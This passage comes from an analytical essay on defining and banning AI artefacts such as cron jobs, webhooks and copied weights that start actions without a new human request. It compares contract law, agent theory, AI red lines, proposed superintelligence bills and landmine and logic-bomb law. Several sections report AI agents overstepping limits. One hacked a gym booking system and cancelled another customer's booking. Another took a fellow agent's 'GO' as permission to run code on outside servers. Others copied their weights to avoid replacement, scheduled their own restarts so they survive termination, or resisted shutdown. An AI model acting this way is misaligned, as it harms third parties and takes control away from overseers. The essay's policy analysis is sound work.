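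UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, takes the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. If a shop's system offers a laptop for one dollar, the offer is the shop's, although an optional article would stop a buyer who must have known about the mistake from relying on the offer.

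These rules all determine who is responsible for an action, not whether anyone asked for it. By the same reasoning, the administrator would be responsible for every disk check started by a job in the administrator's table, including tonight's, which nobody has requested. A ban that borrowed the definition would also reverse its purpose, which in commercial law is to keep a contract valid when no person is present at the moment of action. The proposed line would forbid the artefact because of that absence.

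UNCITRAL's definition covers any computer system "capable of carrying out actions" without necessary human review, while the American definition covers means that somebody actually uses to act without such review. Suppose a shop's system could accept orders by itself, but the owner approves each one by hand. It would be an automated system under UNCITRAL's definition but arguably not an electronic agent under the American one.

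The American definition covers both initiating and responding, so people who apply it don't have to distinguish between them. In one of the comments' examples, a car maker's computer receives information within preset limits and sends an order to a supplier's computer. The car maker's computer was responding to data, though the supplier might say that the car maker initiated the deal. Almost any program's action is a response to something, and cron responds to the clock. The proposed line depends only on whether a person made a request, so a program that acts because of the time or a shortage of parts has initiated its action.

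The comments assume that an electronic agent stays within its preset instructions. They add that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that can act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

### Initiative in two accounts of agency

Computer scientists in the 1990s also tried to define agents. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) described how researchers were already using the word. They found a weak notion of agency in wide use, with four properties: autonomy, an ability to communicate with other agents, reactions to the environment, and pro-activeness. A pro-active agent pursues goals by "taking the initiative", as well as responding to its environment. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) add in their *COMP310* lecture slides that such an agent is "not driven solely by events".

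On this account the cron entry shows no initiative, because it follows a single rule with the time as its condition, but the proposed line would still treat its disk check as initiated. Conversely, if the administrator asks an agent to fix the slow website, the model may decide to rewrite a database query that nobody mentioned. That is pro-active, but the line would not treat it as initiated, because a person asked for the work a minute earlier. Pro-activeness is about how a system chooses what to do, while the line is about what set it going. The line is closer to autonomy, which Wooldridge and Jennings describe as operating without the direct intervention of humans or others.

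In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) set out to separate agents from ordinary software. After comparing ten definitions, they proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", in ways that affect what it senses later. Goals supplied by a designer can count as the agent's own agenda, and they accept that even a thermostat qualifies.

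Their standard example of a program that does not qualify is a payroll program. It "runs once and then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again", and its output does not normally affect its next input. While discussing another definition, though, they ask, without answering, "What if it called itself on a certain day of the month?"

A payroll program that called itself every month would be much like a cron job. It might count as acting over time, but its output would still not normally affect its later input, as the definition requires. The nightly disk check also fails that condition, and so is not an agent by this definition, if it only reports the free space. If it deletes old backups when the disk fills up, it meets the condition because it changes its own later readings, much as a thermostat changes the temperature it measures. Both versions start at 02:00 without a new request,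 so the proposed line would forbid both.

Franklin and Graesser also list temporal continuity among an agent's properties and explain it as being a continuously running process. Read literally, this excludes the hibernating agents on Cloudflare's platform, which have no process while they wait. Such cases would probably not have troubled Franklin and Graesser, who expected their definition to "fail around the edges" and quote a textbook's warning that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. A researcher can accept that uncertainty, but somebody drafting a ban has to decide whether it covers each artefact.

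### "New", "human" and "request"

The E-SIGN Act's definition of an electronic agent adds a few words to the uniform act's, specifying that no individual reviews or acts "at the time of the action or response". Whitaker (2001), in *ESIGN & the UETA*, a set of slides for lawyers, calls this variation "non-material". He is probably right about contracts, since the comments on the uniform act already describe an electronic agent as needing no further attention from a party once that party has activated it. In a ban, the extra words would matter a great deal, because they would prevent a company from arguing that a job approved last year had already received its human review.

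Timing alone is too strict a test, however. Suppose the administrator tells an agent to check the disk once, at 02:00 tonight. Nobody is watching at 02:00, but a person has asked for exactly this check. It seems better to treat a request as new until a person or program has carried it out, so that each request covers one piece of work. Tonight's check would then count as newly requested, but repeating it tomorrow would not. If the agent scheduled the check with a cron entry for that date and nothing removed the entry, it would run again a year later without a new request.

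"Human" looks simpler to define. The American acts refer to review by an "individual", a narrower term than "person", which includes companies and government agencies. UNCITRAL uses "natural person". But requests often arrive indirectly. If the administrator asks one agent to have the disk checked and that agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives its instruction from a program. Few people would call the check unrequested. A human request must therefore be able to pass through a chain of programs, and somebody must be able to trace it back to the person who made it. The label on a message is weak evidence of its origin, as the forged transcripts in Li and colleagues' tests showed.

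The uniform act contains a condition that is useful for defining "request". Under the act, an individual can form a contract with a program by doing something that the individual is free to refuse and "knows or has reason to know" will make the program complete the deal. Clicking a button marked "buy" meets this condition. If a developer uploads code without knowing that a webhook will run tests on it, the developer has not requested the tests, even though the upload causes them. Feng and colleagues found a design that is even further from a request in an add-on for AI companions. It wakes the model after the user has been silent for a set period, so the trigger is human inaction.

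A user can also make a real request that doesn't cover everything the agent does afterward. One woman interviewed by Feng and colleagues had mentioned to her AI companion, in passing, that she regretted not attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, the agent searched the school's website. She had asked for the wake-ups but not for this search. GAIA, an assistant in the same study, acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks, not for intentions the user merely mentioned, so it presumably would not have run the search.

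### Five cases under two readings

These choices can be combined into a broad or a narrow reading of the line. The broad reading counts any human act that sets off the artefact as a request, whoever performs it and for whatever reason. The narrow reading counts only a principal's request for that particular action.

The table applies both to events on the administrator's server, beginning with a plain request for comparison.

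| What happens | What sets it off | A request on the broad reading? | A request on the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administrator tells an agent to check the disk now, and it does | The administrator's message | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger emails the support address, and a webhook starts a model run | The stranger's email | Yes | No |
| The administrator opens a session about the slow website, and an old note leads the model to check the disk | The opening of the session | Yes | No |
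| Another company's AI agent asks the server's agent for a disk check | A program's message | No | No |
| A weekly disk check runs, a year after a person approved it | The clock | No | No |
| The web server sends a page to a visitor | The visitor's click | Yes | No |

The stranger's reason for writing makes no difference on the broad reading. A customer who emails a complaint has made a request, and so has an attacker who emails instructions to delete files. Adding the uniform act's condition about knowledge would not exclude the attacker, who knows what the email is likely to start. The narrow reading excludes the attacker because a stranger is not a principal, but it excludes the customer for the same reason.

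With the old note, the administrator asked for help with the website, which satisfies the broad reading. On the narrow reading, nobody requested the disk check, so stored data has led to an unrequested action even though it could not have started the session. But a full disk can slow a website, and the administrator might regard the check as a sensible part of the job. Anyone applying the narrow reading has to judge what a request includes, and people could reasonably disagree about the same run.

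Under both readings, a request from the other company's agent does not count as a human request, because no person set off the check and no principal asked for it. Nor would the message "GO" that one of OpenAI's agents took from another as permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. The answer changes if the other company's agent is relaying a request from the administrator, but the receiving program may have difficulty distinguishing a relayed request from the agent's own. On Cloudflare's platform, for instance, a call from a coordinating agent and a message from a person go to the same instance of the receiving agent, so the sender would have to attach proof of where the request began.

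The weekly job fails on both readings because the approval only set the job up, and the clock starts each run. Counting the approval as the request, on the grounds that no run would occur without it, would leave the word "new" with no effect, and the broad reading would then allow every trigger that a person had ever approved. Since neither reading depends on who installed the artefact or whether anyone agreed to it, the job gets the same answer as a cron entry that an agent created without telling anyone.

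A web server that waits for visitors does not initiate anything in the ordinary sense, and on the broad reading it is classified that way. The oddest result comes from the narrow reading, on which every page the server sends to a member of the public counts as an action without a request.

### Webhooks and approved automation

Most events that people attach to webhooks are other people's actions, such as uploading code, sending a message, filling in a form or paying, so almost any webhook qualifies under the broad reading. Among the events that can wake a hibernating agent on Cloudflare's platform, a reply to an email and a team member's visit to a dashboard both begin with a human act, though the visitor may only have wanted to look at the dashboard. A GitHub webhook also begins with a human act if a person caused the event.

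On the broad reading, an agent that never consults its principal could stay very active and still comply. A support address that receives 100 customer emails a day would start about twice as many model runs as OpenClaw's default heartbeat, which starts 48 a day. Both sets of runs could have the same prompt and the same access to the server, but only the heartbeat would be unlawful.

A technical objection is that programs send email too, so the webhook can start a run without any human act, and a strict reader could forbid it even on the broad reading. Its owner might answer that a person started the program that sent the email, but a person also started cron, or at least the computer it runs on. If such indirect acts count, the rule forbids hardly any artefact. Otherwise, whether a webhook is allowed depends on whether an automatic newsletter might one day reach its address. A signature on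 the incoming message can show which system sent it, but not whether a person was behind it.

The narrow reading has the opposite problem, because it would forbid automation that its owners chose and that most people would consider harmless, such as the weekly disk check and the tests that run when a developer uploads code. It would also forbid an automatic out-of-office reply, because the person who receives it is rarely the sender's principal. It would even forbid the bookseller's website in the comments on the uniform act. The customer is not the bookseller's principal, so an employee would have to approve each order before the machine confirmed it, a step the 1999 drafters made unnecessary.

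One fix is to let a principal authorise some requests in advance, provided the rule specifies how precise the authorisation must be and how long it lasts. The visitor's click would then be enough, because the website's owner has agreed that visitors may ask for pages. Without those details, the same exception would also cover the weekly job and a heartbeat whose owner has told the model to wake every 30 minutes and do whatever seems useful, since both were authorised in advance.

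One user in Feng and colleagues' study limits what her companion can do based on the kind of action. It asks her to confirm a takeaway order just before paying, but can otherwise act freely. Her confirmation is a new human request for the payment on both readings, even if the agent started the order by itself.

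## Where existing laws and proposals draw the line

A rule against the agent's nightly disk check could apply at any of three moments. It could forbid people to write the script or store it on the server, forbid the cron entry that arms the script by giving it a condition and a listener, or apply only once the check is running. The proposed line about human requests applies at arming. Most rules that scientists and lawmakers have proposed for AI apply either earlier, when a developer builds a system, or later, when somebody puts it to use.

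### Red lines on self-copying

In March 2024, IDAIS issued a red line that an AI system must not be "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. The words "able to" make this a limit on what developers may build, so a system that could copy itself crosses the line even if it never has. Under IDAIS's red line on power seeking, an AI system should not "take actions" that unduly increase its power, so a system crosses that line only by doing something.

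Suppose the agent on the backup server copies its own weights and harness to the second disk, and nobody starts the copy. The IDAIS wording does not require a copy to run, so making the copy is enough to show that the agent had the forbidden ability. Most researchers who test for self-replication, however, count only a copy that works. If the administrator had copied the files by hand, the agent would not have crossed the line, even though the disk would hold the same data.

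A cron entry that will copy the weights at 02:00 is a similar case. If the agent wrote the entry without help, it was able to bring about a copy without help, whether or not 02:00 ever comes. But an entry that only starts the same agent again each night makes no copy. An agent could run for years from a job it had scheduled for itself without crossing this red line, unless the runs also improved it. (IDAIS does not explain whether an agent that saves useful notes has improved itself.)

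The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), issued in September by The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The call doesn't list any red lines, but the organisers' explanatory text gives examples. One would stop developers from building or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" unless a person has explicitly authorised it. The organisers add that the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions.

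This example also depends on capability, but it specifically prohibits people from developing or deploying such a system. Suppose a developer finishes training a model, discovers in tests that it can replicate, and puts the weights in storage. Development is over and storage is not deployment, so it is unclear whether the developer must delete the weights. The IDAIS wording is no clearer, because a file of weights that nobody runs is arguably not "able to" do anything.

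Both texts are stricter than they first appear, because a program that can copy files after a person agrees can usually also copy them when nobody has agreed. Read literally, the two red lines therefore require either a model too weak to copy itself or a lock outside the model, such as a file permission that only a person can grant. IDAIS goes further by requiring human assistance as well as approval. An agent that got permission and then made the copy entirely by itself would have shown that it didn't need the assistance.

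Another of the Global Call's examples is a ban on developing AI systems that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control of them. This comes closer to covering leftover triggers. If an agent has scheduled its own restart on ten machines, ending the current process on each one does not terminate the agent, even if each run lasts only a few seconds.

The World Economic Forum (2025) separates red lines on harmful uses of AI from those on harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and puts "unauthorized self-replication" in the second group. A rule against the behaviour itself would apply only once a system had copied itself. By then the copy might be on a machine the developer doesn't control, which is a reason to define the red line by the ability to self-replicate.

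Neither IDAIS nor the Global Call defines approval or authorisation. "Explicit" presumably means that silence is not enough, but it leaves open how specific the approval must be and how long it lasts. An engineer who tells an agent to keep a service running through heavy traffic has arguably authorised a second copy of the agent, though not explicitly. Another engineer might approve 200 copies a day without reading the requests, and each approval would still be explicit and human.

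### The UK superintelligence bill

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the British campaign group ControlAI drafted for Parliament, contains a more detailed test of human involvement. It would ban any AI system that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security by neutralising or circumventing the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. It would also restrict what ControlAI calls precursor skills, abilities that suggest an AI system is approaching that level.

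Ministers would have to name four skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the AI system can exercise it "independently". A system acts independently if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", if people only supply resources and access or carry out the system's directions, or if they otherwise lack "meaningful human direction or control over the material steps".

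An engineer's approval of 200 copies without reading them would probably count as perfunctory under this definition. The definition also differs from the proposed line because it depends on who directs the work, while the proposed line depends on who starts it. In the experiment by Air and colleagues in which copies spread through four countries, a person gave one prompt and the agents did the rest. The first break-in would count as requested under the proposed line, but under ControlAI's definition the agents acted independently because no person directed the steps. Conversely, if a timer starts an agent every night and an employee makes each important decision, the run begins without a request but the agent does not act independently.

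The four skills do not include persistence or replication. Yet Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the bill, told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be capable of "replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The listed skills cover some of what an AI system would need to spread. It would have to break into other people's computers or pay for its own, and the draft defines the financial skill to include getting enough money to acquire infrastructure. An agent that leaves a cron entry on a server where it already has permission needs none of the four skills. Ministers could add persistence to the list with Parliament's approval.

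The draft applies to fewer programs than the proposed line does. It defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. The program that checks the disk every 60 seconds does not qualify, nor does a fixed script that cron starts at 02:00. If a cron job starts a harness that runs a model, the model does qualify.

ControlAI's draft would prohibit automated AI research, and it sets a stricter test of approval there. An AI system acts with "material autonomy" if it influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage". General permission from last year would not meet this test if the system has since chosen a new method. But the wording does not require a separate approval for each stage, so a researcher who specified ten stages in detail on Monday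 could perhaps let the agent work through them by Friday.

The draft handles the moments in a system's life in different ways:

| Moment | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Making | Developing a superintelligent system, intentionally or recklessly, is an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Work designed to improve a precursor skill materially counts as helping to develop one. |
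| Storing | There is no separate offence of possession. After a conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of relevant weights, copies and backups, and normally their destruction. |
| Deploying or operating | Doing either intentionally is an offence, and each further day counts as a new one. |
| Running, before any conviction | Ministers can order a person to stop an activity or stop using a system. |

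Someone who receives a copy of the weights and leaves it on a disk may therefore commit no offence, as long as keeping it does not help anyone develop the system. The draft has no separate provision for arming. If a company scheduled a superintelligent system to start next Tuesday, a prosecutor might argue that the schedule already amounted to "deployment", which the draft does not define. Ministers could issue a suspension notice before a court decided the question, provided that the recipient was likely to break the law and they believed the activity risked contributing to the development of such a system.

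Ministers could also issue a preservation notice, which forbids a person to delete or alter specified data or systems. Together, a suspension notice and a preservation notice could stop a process and keep its files as evidence. If those files included a job table, an order to preserve it unchanged would also preserve its triggers, so the suspension notice would have to require the person to turn off cron.

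ControlAI published the bill on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Sobel presented it the next day. The clauses described here come from an earlier draft. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the introduced bill's definition of superintelligence with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". This trivial change shows that ControlAI revised the text, so other clauses may also differ.

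The bill has little chance of becoming law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was considering narrower national security measures. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

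A House of Commons committee has asked for a law that would apply during development as well as after deployment. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a proposed regulator that could pause risky training, block deployment and suspend services. The committee heard that developers cannot reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely. This is a practical argument for acting early, because suspending a company's service does not remove the copies on other people's disks.

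### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a similar ban on 23 September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition includes any system that "can easily be modified" to do so, so the ban would depend on more than a system's present settings. A rule on initiation that used the same wording would cover nearly every computer, since anyone can easily add a scheduled job to one.

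The act would create a federal agency to monitor advanced AI "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The sponsors give "subverting shutdown commands" as one example. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office mentioned dangerous capabilities in an earlier announcement, but without this example.

The summary does not explain what counts as subverting a command. An agent clearly subverts one if it registers itself with a supervisor so that it will restart after an administrator kills it. The word fits less well if an administrator set up the supervisor to keep a service available, even though the agent restarts just as quickly. It also doesn't clearly fit the background task that Claude Code wrongly reported as stopped, since nothing suggests the model meant the command to fail. A rule about the capability alone would be a problem too, because any agent with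 shell access and enough permission can write a start-up entry, and the agency could hardly remove that capability from a model without making it useless for administering servers.

The summary also tasks the agency with supervising the destruction of superintelligence. Unlike the British draft, it does not make destruction depend on a conviction. It does not mention backups, though destroying a system would achieve little if a working copy survived elsewhere.

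Casar emphasised at a press call that the bill targets AI systems that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This resembles the IDAIS red line on self-improvement, but the sponsors' summary contains no separate ban on self-copying. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

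Other proposals apply while a system is running. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. The companies would also have to build the technical means to do this.

Such an order would affect the three grades differently. If the administrator's harness used a model that the government had shut down, the nightly job would still start the harness at 02:00, but the harness would get no reply. The disk checker would keep running because it uses no model, and the notes would remain on the disk. Once the company restored the model, the next nightly run would proceed normally unless someone had removed the cron entry.

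ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would have given British ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres during AI emergencies. The government has rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq. Cutting the power to a data centre ends every process running there, but start-up entries and job tables on its disks take effect again when the power returns.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. According to the summary on Congress Docket, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes "long-term autonomous operation", so how long a system can work unaided matters. But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A company that ran an agent every night on its own servers, for its own staff, would not be deploying it, however long this went on. According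 to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the department running the programme would have to report to Congress on behaviours found in testing, including self-replication capabilities.

### Developers' rules for their own models

AI companies also write rules for their models, and some of these cover work that continues after a person has stopped paying attention. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gained a section on autonomous work in 2025. The model should keep to a scope agreed with the people it works for. The scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop to ask. The scope must also include a shutdown timer, which is a time or measurable condition at which the model stops unless someone explicitly approves a new scope.

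This rule lets the model act without a new request for each action but requires new approval when the time runs out. An agent that followed it would not set up an endless series of its own model runs. The rule is less clear about whether the timer covers what the agent leaves behind. The agent on the backup server could stop on time and leave its disk checker running, because the checker is a separate program. Cron would not enforce the time limit either, since a standard cron entry has no field for an end date. ChatGPT lets users create recurring tasks that never end. These tasks fit the rule only if the user's choice counts as setting the scope, or if each run counts as a separate piece of work.

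Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. It says that if Claude notices that no human is aware a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close, and should at least seek human attention before continuing. Unlike a time limit, this rule depends on what people know. A job in its second year would be acceptable if the administrator still followed its reports, but a job that everyone had forgotten after a week would not.

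The constitution also covers stored data. When Claude writes memories for itself, or instructions for itself or other agents, it should make them clear and make any relevant approvals easy to verify. A note saying only "Check the disk again" would fall short, because a later session could not tell who requested the check or whether anyone had approved it. A better note would give the name of the administrator who requested the check, the date of the request and the reason for it. Such a note could still be forged, but an honest one would be easier to verify.

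Anthropic tells Claude to treat an approval relayed by another agent as a report that someone gave approval, unless the relaying agent has the authority to give it. Delegating a task does not create new authority. Under this rule, an agent should not have accepted "GO" from a fellow agent as permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. The red lines of IDAIS and the Global Call contain no comparable rule.

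These documents guide training, and a model may fail to follow them. They also work only while a model is running. The disk checker cannot detect that everyone has forgotten it, because its code checks only the disk. For such programs, the model has to apply the rule earlier, when deciding what to install and for how long. Claude Code's seven-day limit on recurring tasks is firmer in one respect, because ordinary code enforces it whatever the model decides.

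The companies' safety frameworks bind the developer rather than the model, and they apply during development. The Global Call cites OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Such a threshold applies whether or not the model leaves anything behind.

### Landmines as an analogy

Rules about dangerous objects that act after their owners have left are older than AI. A landmine is a physical version of a dormant trigger, with a condition, a mechanism that detects that condition, and an action. The analogy is limited, because most cron jobs are useful and harmless, and deleting one is much safer than clearing a mine.

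The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 applies to mines designed to be exploded by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" and to injure or kill people. Countries that join it agree never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer these mines, though they may keep a small number for purposes such as training in mine clearance. The definition depends on what sets the mine off, but the ban covers mines in storage as well as mines in the ground.

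A rule for AI could work the same way, defining forbidden artefacts by how they start to act and banning people from keeping them even when switched off. This would be much harder to apply to software than to mines, which are still mines when stored in a warehouse. A cron entry on a backup disk is only text until someone restores it to a folder that cron reads.

The convention also distinguishes between devices set off by the victim and devices set off by an operator. Some munitions can work either way. With a tripwire, they are anti-personnel mines and therefore unlawful. If they explode only when a soldier watching the area presses a button, the convention does not cover them. Like the proposed line, this distinction depends on whether a person decides on the action at the time.

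On the broad reading of the proposed line, any human act that causes an action counts as a request for it, so a person who steps on a mine has requested the explosion. This absurd result supports adding the uniform act's condition that the person at least have reason to know what their act will do.

Countries have disagreed about whether "designed" in the convention refers to the maker's purpose or the mine's actual effect. The convention does not cover mines meant for vehicles, but some of these have fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off. The same question would arise if an agent's owner wrote a checklist as a reminder for humans and the agent's heartbeat process later began to read it.

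Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, allows anti-personnel mines but limits how long some of them can remain active. When aircraft or artillery scatter such mines from a distance, at least 90% of the activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup feature that deactivates it. With both features, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

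The backup feature makes the mine depend on a component, such as a battery, that irreversibly runs out. This is safer than relying only on a self-destruct mechanism, which can fail and leave the mine active. Claude Code's expiring tasks resemble self-destruction, because a program has to run correctly to delete them. An access key that expires, or a prepaid budget that nobody tops up, is more like the battery. The cron entry might still start the harness every night, but the harness could no longer get an answer from the model. Neither measure would stop the disk-checking script, which needs no key and costs almost nothing to run.

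The protocol lets soldiers hand-lay mines that lack these features if they mark, fence and guard the area. They must also clear it before they leave, unless another country's forces take over these duties. The software equivalent might be to list a permanent job in a public inventory with a named person responsible for it. When that person left, someone would have to remove the job or pass on the responsibility. The forgotten agents that Arrakis Security found in its customers' systems had no such owner.

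### Logic bombs and the moment of liability

The closest precedent in computer law is the logic bomb, code that someone hides in a system to cause damage when a condition is met. It is a dormant trigger under the definitions used here. It is only an analogy for what agents leave behind, which may not be intended to do harm.

Davis Lu, a software developer, worked for a company in Ohio that reduced his responsibilities in 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had planted malicious code on its systems by August 2019. Some of it created endless new tasks until servers crashed. Another part checked whether Lu's account was still active in the company's user directory, and would lock out everyone else if it was not. The lockout took effect on 9 September 2019, when the company disabled his account, and affected thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025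 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

The employee who disabled the account triggered the lockout without asking for it, and Lu did not need to do anything more that day. The law held Lu responsible because he had written the condition and intended the result.

Lu's case does not settle whether planting the code would have been enough, because by the time of his trial the crashing servers and the lockout had already caused plenty of damage. The federal statute, section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it an offence to knowingly transmit code and, as a result, intentionally cause damage without authorisation, so the completed offence requires damage.

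The same statute also punishes attempts, and prosecutors have won cases in which the logic bomb never went off. In October 2008, Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, hid a script set to wipe data from its servers on 31 January 2009. Another engineer found it within days. A jury convicted Makwana in 2010, and he received a 41-month prison sentence. Yung-Hsun Lin, an administrator at Medco Health Solutions, planted a bomb that failed to go off in April 2004 because of a programming error. He fixed the error and reset the bomb for the following year, but a colleague discovered it in January 2005. Lin pleaded guilty and received 30 months.

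In American law, a person can be liable for planting a dormant trigger if prosecutors can prove intent. The damage done when the trigger fires completes the offence. British law covers planting more directly. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the offence by doing an unauthorised act to a computer with intent to impair its operation, or recklessly as to whether the act will do so. The computer need not fail. Section 3A covers an even earlier step, making a tool with the intention that someone use it for such an offence.

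All of these offences depend on a person's state of mind, and most also require a lack of authorisation. A nightly disk check that the administrator approved would be lawful, even though it starts without a new request. A cron entry that deletes backups is harder to judge if an agent wrote it during an ordinary repair. The agent is not a person a court could convict, so prosecutors would have to show that someone who built, instructed or supervised it had the required state of mind.

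## Whether the power to initiate action is the right line for a ban

To apply the proposed line, an inspector needs to know only whether an artefact can start an action without a new human request. Unlike the logic-bomb offences, the line does not depend on anyone's intent. No legislature has considered a ban in this form, so the arguments for and against it here are original analysis, except where a source is named.

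### The case for the line

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that users can take a shower or go to sleep while an agent works, which he regards as the defining feature of AI agents. A user who is watching can interrupt after the first bad command, but if a nightly job starts deleting the wrong backups at 02:00, the administrator may not find out until the office opens. A ban on the power to initiate action targets these unattended starts. When someone requests a run, they might not watch it, but at least one person knows that it has begun.

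A ban drawn at this line would also allow ordinary files. Most of what a coding agent leaves behind is the code its user asked for, and banning those files would make the agent useless. Inspectors could ignore ordinary files and concentrate on job tables, start-up entries, hooks, webhooks and the process list.

Some software already produces parts of such an inventory. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that lists its background tasks with their process numbers, status and running time, and can end them. GitLab's *Keep recurring work moving with scheduled automations* describes a page on GitLab, a software development service, that shows scheduled and event-based jobs together, with each job's number of runs and success rate. The harness shows only the tasks it is tracking, and GitLab shows only jobs on its own platform, so an inspector would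 still have to search the operating system for the rest.

Defining the line by what an artefact can do, rather than by its type, prevents an agent from evading the ban by switching to another type. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment in which agents live through weeks of replayed events, compares three ways an agent can arrange to be woken: sleeping for a set time, leaving a watcher that filters incoming news, or creating scheduled jobs. Any of the three lets the agent wake whenever it likes. A ban on scheduled jobs alone would therefore achieve little, whereas the proposed line covers all three.

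The line also roughly matches the step from level 0 to level 1 on Raizada's scale of persistence. At level 0, nothing outlives the parent process. Level 1 includes hidden background processes, level 2 includes scheduled relaunches, and at level 5, the highest, a program persists in the hardware or in the software that runs virtual machines. The proposed line would forbid most of what is above level 0, but not a background server that only waits for its owner's requests.

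### Harm that starts with a request

An Australian man reportedly asked an AI agent this year to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class. According to Anadolu, the agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation. The man had asked for a booking, so the agent did not initiate action in the sense meant by the proposed ban.

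Supporters of the line can answer that it governs what agents leave behind, and that other rules cover what they do while running. Hacking a booking system is already illegal in most countries. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* advises users to require approval before an agent sends messages, changes files or makes purchases. That requirement depends on an action's consequences and applies no matter how the run began.

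This is a reasonable division of labour, but it makes the benefit of drawing the line there hard to estimate. Thickstun warns against treating every recent incident as evidence of rogue AI, and thinks companies gain from the publicity. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, replies that similar behaviour has now appeared in too many tests to be a publicity stunt. Both were talking mainly about runs that people had started, so neither view gives much support to a rule specifically about what runs leave behind.

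### Copied weights at rest

Suppose an agent copies a model's weights from the developer's server to rented storage elsewhere, and nobody runs the copy. A ban based on the power to initiate action would permit the files, because they initiate nothing.

Air and colleagues divided their replication experiment into eight milestones. The sixth was copying the weights, and the last two were starting the model on the new machine and getting an answer from it. A person who found the weights could take those last two steps instead of the agent. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and others in which models, told that developers would replace them, sometimes tried to copy their weights to external servers. In that scenario, the copying was worrying even if the copy never ran.

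Existing rules treat idle copies inconsistently. The IDAIS red line on replication includes "exact copies". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica, including the application code and the software needed to run it, so idle weights do not qualify.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), now law, comes closer to covering them. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, and large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. But if somebody takes the weights without authorisation, the developer must report it as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An inactive copy on a rented disk would not qualify under that clause. Another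 clause might cover it if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's scaling policy originally listed autonomous replication among the thresholds for stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. These changes concern a model's ability to replicate and do not mean that either company tolerates unauthorised copies.

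A ban on AI that can initiate actions would not cover a stored copy until somebody starts it. Applying the ban at that point is little help if the storage belongs to a criminal or is in a country without the rule. It is better to accept this gap and forbid unauthorised copying separately. The separate rule would have to depend on permission, since developers routinely back up weights and anybody may download an open model.

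Copied weights are easier to detect in transit than a leftover note. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company limits how fast data can leave its systems, so that moving something as large as a model's weights takes longer and stands out. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to leave, while a one-kilobyte note would take a thousandth of a second. This protects weights only while they are inside a company that monitors its traffic.

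### The published package

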